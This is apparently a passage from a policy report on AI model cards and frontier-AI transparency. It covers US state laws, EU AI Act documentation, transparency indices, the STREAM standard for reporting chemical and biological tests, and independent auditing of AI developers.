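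A developer that redacts its report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the original for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Large developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, so a promise in a framework to publish test results can become a legal duty. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so damage to its reputation may be the stronger deterrent.

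New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says most of the changes bring the act into line with California's law. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* lists the release date, languages and types of output among the contents of the act's transparency report. The two laws differ more in enforcement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that New York's Department of Financial Services can make further rules.

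The federal government opposes both laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a proposal to override such laws. The proposal had not become law as of July 2026.

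EU regulators can get more information about a model than the public can. The documentation form covers a model's architecture, number of parameters, computing power and energy use, several of which are missing from the cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude. The EU's AI Office can request the completed form, and companies that build on the model receive parts of it. The public gets only a summary of the training data, which the AI Act requires separately. xAI published one for Grok 4.5. Free, open-source models are exempt from the form unless they pose systemic risk.

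The safety report is closer to a system card, as it covers the developer's risk assessment, safeguards and reasons for releasing the model. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the company sends an interim version first. The office gets the full text unless national security law forbids this. A company that hasn't signed the code must still comply with the AI Act, but may do so in other ways.

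### How complete are the cards?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The indicators cover how a company builds a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The average was 40, compared with 58 in the previous edition, from May 2024 (aicatnews, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

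The fall may partly reflect changes in the index and in who took part, so it doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. In 2024, developers gave the researchers previously unpublished information that satisfied an average of 16.6 indicators. Without it, the average score would have been about 41. In 2025, only seven companies submitted reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Some of those six, which include Anthropic and xAI, might have scored higher if they had taken part.

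*AI Transparency Atlas* reached a very different result for xAI, placing it with Microsoft and Anthropic at about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The study used AI models to score public documentation for 50 models, for less than $3 in total. Safety testing and critical risks made up 45% of each score, so a company could do well while disclosing little about its training data. Neither score measures xAI's openness in general, partly because the Index scored Grok 3 and the Atlas scored the newer Grok 4.1, for which xAI had published a card.

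The largest gaps in the Atlas concerned deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety. The researchers also found 947 different section names across the documentation for five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards. Usage information appeared under 97 names, so even readers who know what to look for may struggle to find it.

More people depend on popular models, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly developers documented their open-weight models. The developer's identity better predicted which safety topics a card covered. Liang and colleagues had found that the most downloaded models on Hugging Face had fuller cards. The findings may differ because Liang and colleagues studied models of every kind, not only large, general-purpose ones.

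### Scoring the chemical and biological tests

The studies above mostly measure whether a topic appears. STREAM is a standard for how developers report tests made up of questions about chemical and biological risks. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, charities and AI companies, and published it in August 2025 with a three-page template.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

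| Group | One of the questions |
| --- | --- |
| Relevance to the threat | Which result would rule a dangerous ability in or out? |
| Construction and grading | How many questions are there, and who or what grades them? |
| Getting the model's best performance | Which version did the developer test, and with which safeguards active? |
| Performance | How many times did the developer run the test, and how uncertain is the score? |
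| Comparison | How well do human experts do? |
| Interpretation | What evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong? |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so no test has to meet all 28. Answering the question about versions and safeguards would remove much of the uncertainty about which configuration produced a result. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the card.

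*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the text separately, then all three researchers settled any differences. They then invited the companies to object. The researchers were judging the reports against a standard all three had helped to write, but they published their reasons for each score.

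OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria for one test of laboratory procedures, but only eight of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most five of 19. Combined, the three companies' best reporting on each criterion at least partly met 16 of 23 and fully met eight, so they could improve a good deal by copying one another.

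None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or specified what evidence would disprove the conclusions. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or just recalling facts.

Missing details can change what a score seems to mean. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed readers that it was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is much more worrying.

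In another case, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version probably no longer distinguished between the models. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it.

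Reed and colleagues chose three reports that were already among the most detailed, and all of them came out before STREAM. Their scores don't show whether the much longer cards of 2026 are better. The GPT-5.5 card at least partly meets one of the objections by setting a threshold for further investigation on a biochemistry test.

### Who can check a card?

The outside testers quoted in a card have often used the model before its release, but they depend on the company for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention such testers only in general terms, with little about their methods. A company can also choose which of their findings to print. Testers reduce this problem when they publish their own reports, which readers can compare with the company's summary. SecureBio published reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it follows written rules on independence.

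Open-weight models are easier to check because a tester doesn't need the developer's permission. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but rated it as similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The two ratings don't strictly conflict because they cover different abilities, but CAISI's would give a buyer a more modest impression of the model.

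For closed models, much of the government's checking is confidential. An executive order signed on 2 June 2026 lets federal agencies examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but developers can decline (Newsday, 2026). The framework for these reviews was also confidential, and advocacy groups asked the president to publish it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The European Commission reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

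Regulators have legal powers that testers lack. California's attorney general can act against misleading claims, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to repeat a company's tests before it publishes a card. The state also relies on insiders, since the law protects employees who report certain dangers or violations. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have little incentive to mislead in their reports on internal use, but acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to confirm those reports without access to the models. The EU's AI Office is better placed to check developers' claims because it receives the full safety report.

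Professional auditors may soon have a larger role. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the findings.

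In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards, and aim to hold a board committee meeting, by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of these commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or have its cards audited. An auditor might find that a classifier misses far more harmful requests than the card indicates, and the public might never learn of it.

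Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly move disclosure out of public view. Confidential checks are useful because they can cover details that would be dangerous to publish, but a business choosing a model can't use a report that only a regulator or a board has seen. A short public statement from the checker, giving the scope of the check and the main disagreements, would help without revealing how to defeat a safeguard.

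### Should every card follow the same template?

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. One practical argument for letting developers choose the form of their cards is that products differ. A video generator needs tests for misuse of people's likenesses, while a programming agent needs tests for unauthorised actions. Methods also change quickly, and a law requiring the nine sections proposed in 2018 might have left no obvious place for GPT-4's red teaming results. A long compulsory form could also take staff away from testing, especially at small companies.

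The argument for a template is that a company free to choose what it reports can leave out an unfavourable result without anyone noticing. If every card had a line for the share of harmful requests that a classifier misses, readers would notice if it were left blank. McCaslin and colleagues also argue that a common standard would save time, because developers write cards under commercial pressure and often combine work from several teams. They compare STREAM with the CONSORT guidelines for medical trials, which specify what researchers should report but let them choose their own methods.

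*EvalCards* (2025) proposes templates, with completed examples, designed to be filled in without expensive new tests. That would help small developers, but it would also let a company complete the form with weak tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence that their tests are good. STREAM has the same limit because it grades the reporting of a test rather than the test itself.

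The strongest case is for requiring a short core and leaving the rest of the card to the developer. The core could include the exact version and safeguards tested, the number of runs, a human comparison where one makes sense, both error rates for each classifier, and the names of outside testers with links to their own reports. Most of these already appear in at least one company's card, so it is possible to publish them. Of these, SB 53 requires only a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved, and it only encourages developers to follow the industry's best practices.
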